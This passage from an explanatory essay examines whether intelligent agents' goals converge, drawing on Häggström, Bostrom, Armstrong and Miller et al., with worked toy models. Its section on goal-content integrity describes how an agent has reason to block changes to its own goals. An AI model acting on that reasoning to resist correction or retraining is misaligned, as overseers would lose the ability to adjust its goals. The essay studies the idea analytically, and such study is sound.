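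Häggström lists three conditions that would have to hold for moral truth to play that role, and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". An objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they hold together, but he gives the combination a probability above zero and accepts that, if it held, most of his reasoning about why an AI would keep its goals would fail.

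*Convergence and Compromise* argues that people are unlikely to converge on the right values and act on them, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct view may seem strange or even alien to most people, and they might learn it without being motivated to act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate, people might prefer not to learn a view that would make them act against their own interests.

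According to the essay, there is little reason to expect different people's reflection to end in the same place if there are no moral facts. Even two people who accepted classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, would still have to agree on what wellbeing is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. These open choices are "free parameters" in the essay's terms. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simplicity, or how far to depart from one's present views because of an argument. One person's reflection might then move towards 0.7 and another's towards 0.2, like the two agents that each had their own rule.

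The essay compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot are still close after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If each takes random one-unit steps left or right along a line, the typical distance between them is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If a common pull also halved the distance between them before every step, the typical distance would level off at about 1.6 units. For it to reach zero, the random steps would also have to shrink, as the noise does in Q-learning.

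The essay doesn't prove that views will diverge. It grants that much of today's moral disagreement may rest on factual mistakes or errors in reasoning that advanced AI could help correct. It also sets a demanding standard for agreement, which must be precise enough to produce a future close to the best possible. People who fell short of that standard could still agree on many choices. Campolo would deny that the badness of extreme suffering is a free parameter.

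### Why an agent might keep its goals

Reflection can change an agent's goal only if the agent allows it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents usually have a reason to prevent this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The forum reply about the agent that wants paperclips and declines to become a stamp collector relies on the same principle.

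Suppose that A, in the two-room world, could replace its w of 1 with B's w of 0. By its present standard, A can expect a discounted total of 10 if it keeps its goal and 0 if it adopts B's, because it would then go to L and stay there. A therefore keeps its goal. The map on goals is again the identity, but now because of A's own choice.

Häggström reports an objection to this reasoning from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström replied that if it did switch, its real goal had always been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which would be in doubt if the Tall Order were true. Campolo's agent is also harder to fit into this calculation than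 A, because it begins with competing forces and no single goal by which to judge a change.

Bostrom presents goal-content integrity alongside the orthogonality thesis, but the two are separate claims. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, and by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, since an agent could be highly intelligent in this sense without being fully rational.

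In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that are too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also says he is not trying to show how goals and intelligence vary over time. Orthogonality in this sense therefore doesn't rule out a convergence theorem for goals, because agents with every value of w could exist today and some rule could still move each agent's w to 0.7.

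Armstrong gives separate arguments against convergence, one of which concerns designers. If all superintelligent systems built by people had to end up with one of a few goals, designers with any other goal would fail to build a system that shared it, even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. A self-improving AI would be just as unable to preserve its goal.

Another argument uses an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Connecting an Oracle to a less intelligent agent with any goal would create a superintelligent agent with that goal, because the less intelligent agent could ask the Oracle which action would best achieve it. Policy iteration already works this way on a small scale, since it works equally well for A's rewards and B's.

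Armstrong adds that even if designers fail to give an AI the goal they intend, that doesn't support convergence, since such accidents might equally make goals more varied. This is a fair point in general, but accidents can also be systematic, as when one CoinRun agent after another learned to run to the right.

These arguments make it hard to believe that intelligence by itself makes agents' goals converge. They are weaker against the suggestion that agents could keep their goals but would sometimes do better to change them. Bostrom lists several situations where this might happen. For example, an agent might adopt honouring agreements as a final goal so that others can trust it and will make deals with it.

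### Agreement through competition

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea into an argument for possible convergence. The paper accepts the weak version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, but disputes the strong version, which says that nearly every combination is possible in any given environment.

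In their account, a rational agent changes its utility function only if it expects the change to bring better results as judged by its current one. Usually, it can expect this only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she can believe it, and the AI may benefit even by its original utility function.

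Each change has to satisfy the agent's current goal, but a series of changes can still lead far from its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that every later change also satisfy its original goal.

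The argument for convergence concerns what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, which has four features:

- Many AI systems compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- A system that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All of them have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

Let p be the share of an agent's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, and assume that a higher p brings more resources. Any agent that keeps more of its original goal than its rivals do will then die, so p approaches 1 among the survivors.

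This does supply a force that could move goals together. Write G for an agent's original goal and S for the part that competition favours. If S is the same for everyone, the difference between two agents' utility functions is

$$U_A - U_B = (1-p)\,(G_A - G_B).$$

If the agents halve the weight on their original goals ten times, 1 − p falls to 1/1024 and the difference between them shrinks by the same factor, as it did when w moved halfway to 0.7. This result depends on the four features of the environment and on there being a single best S. It doesn't follow from any theorem about learning algorithms.

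Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility, and they raise several doubts about it. Different utility functions might be best in different parts of the universe. Agents that came to share goals might also find it easier to cooperate, which would weaken the competition that had made their goals converge.

The best utility function for an agent may also depend on the utility functions of other agents. In one of their examples, an aggressive agent does best against a passive one, but two aggressive agents waste their resources on fighting. For illustration, suppose an aggressive agent gets 3 against a passive one and 0 against another aggressive one, while a passive agent gets 1 against an aggressive one and 2 against another passive one. If a share x of the population is aggressive, aggressive agents average 3(1 − x) and passive ones 2 − x. These averages are equal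 when x is ½. If either type makes up more than half the population, it does worse than the other, so competition preserves both utility functions.

Even a single best utility function might not give the agents a common aim. Miller and colleagues note that cooperation would become harder if the function included rival goals, such as each agent's own survival. S would then be indexical, with one version for A and another for B, and the difference between them would become

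$$U_A - U_B = (1-p)\,(G_A - G_B) + p\,(S_A - S_B).$$

As p approaches 1, the agents stop disagreeing about rooms or paperclips, and almost all their remaining conflict is over which of them survives.
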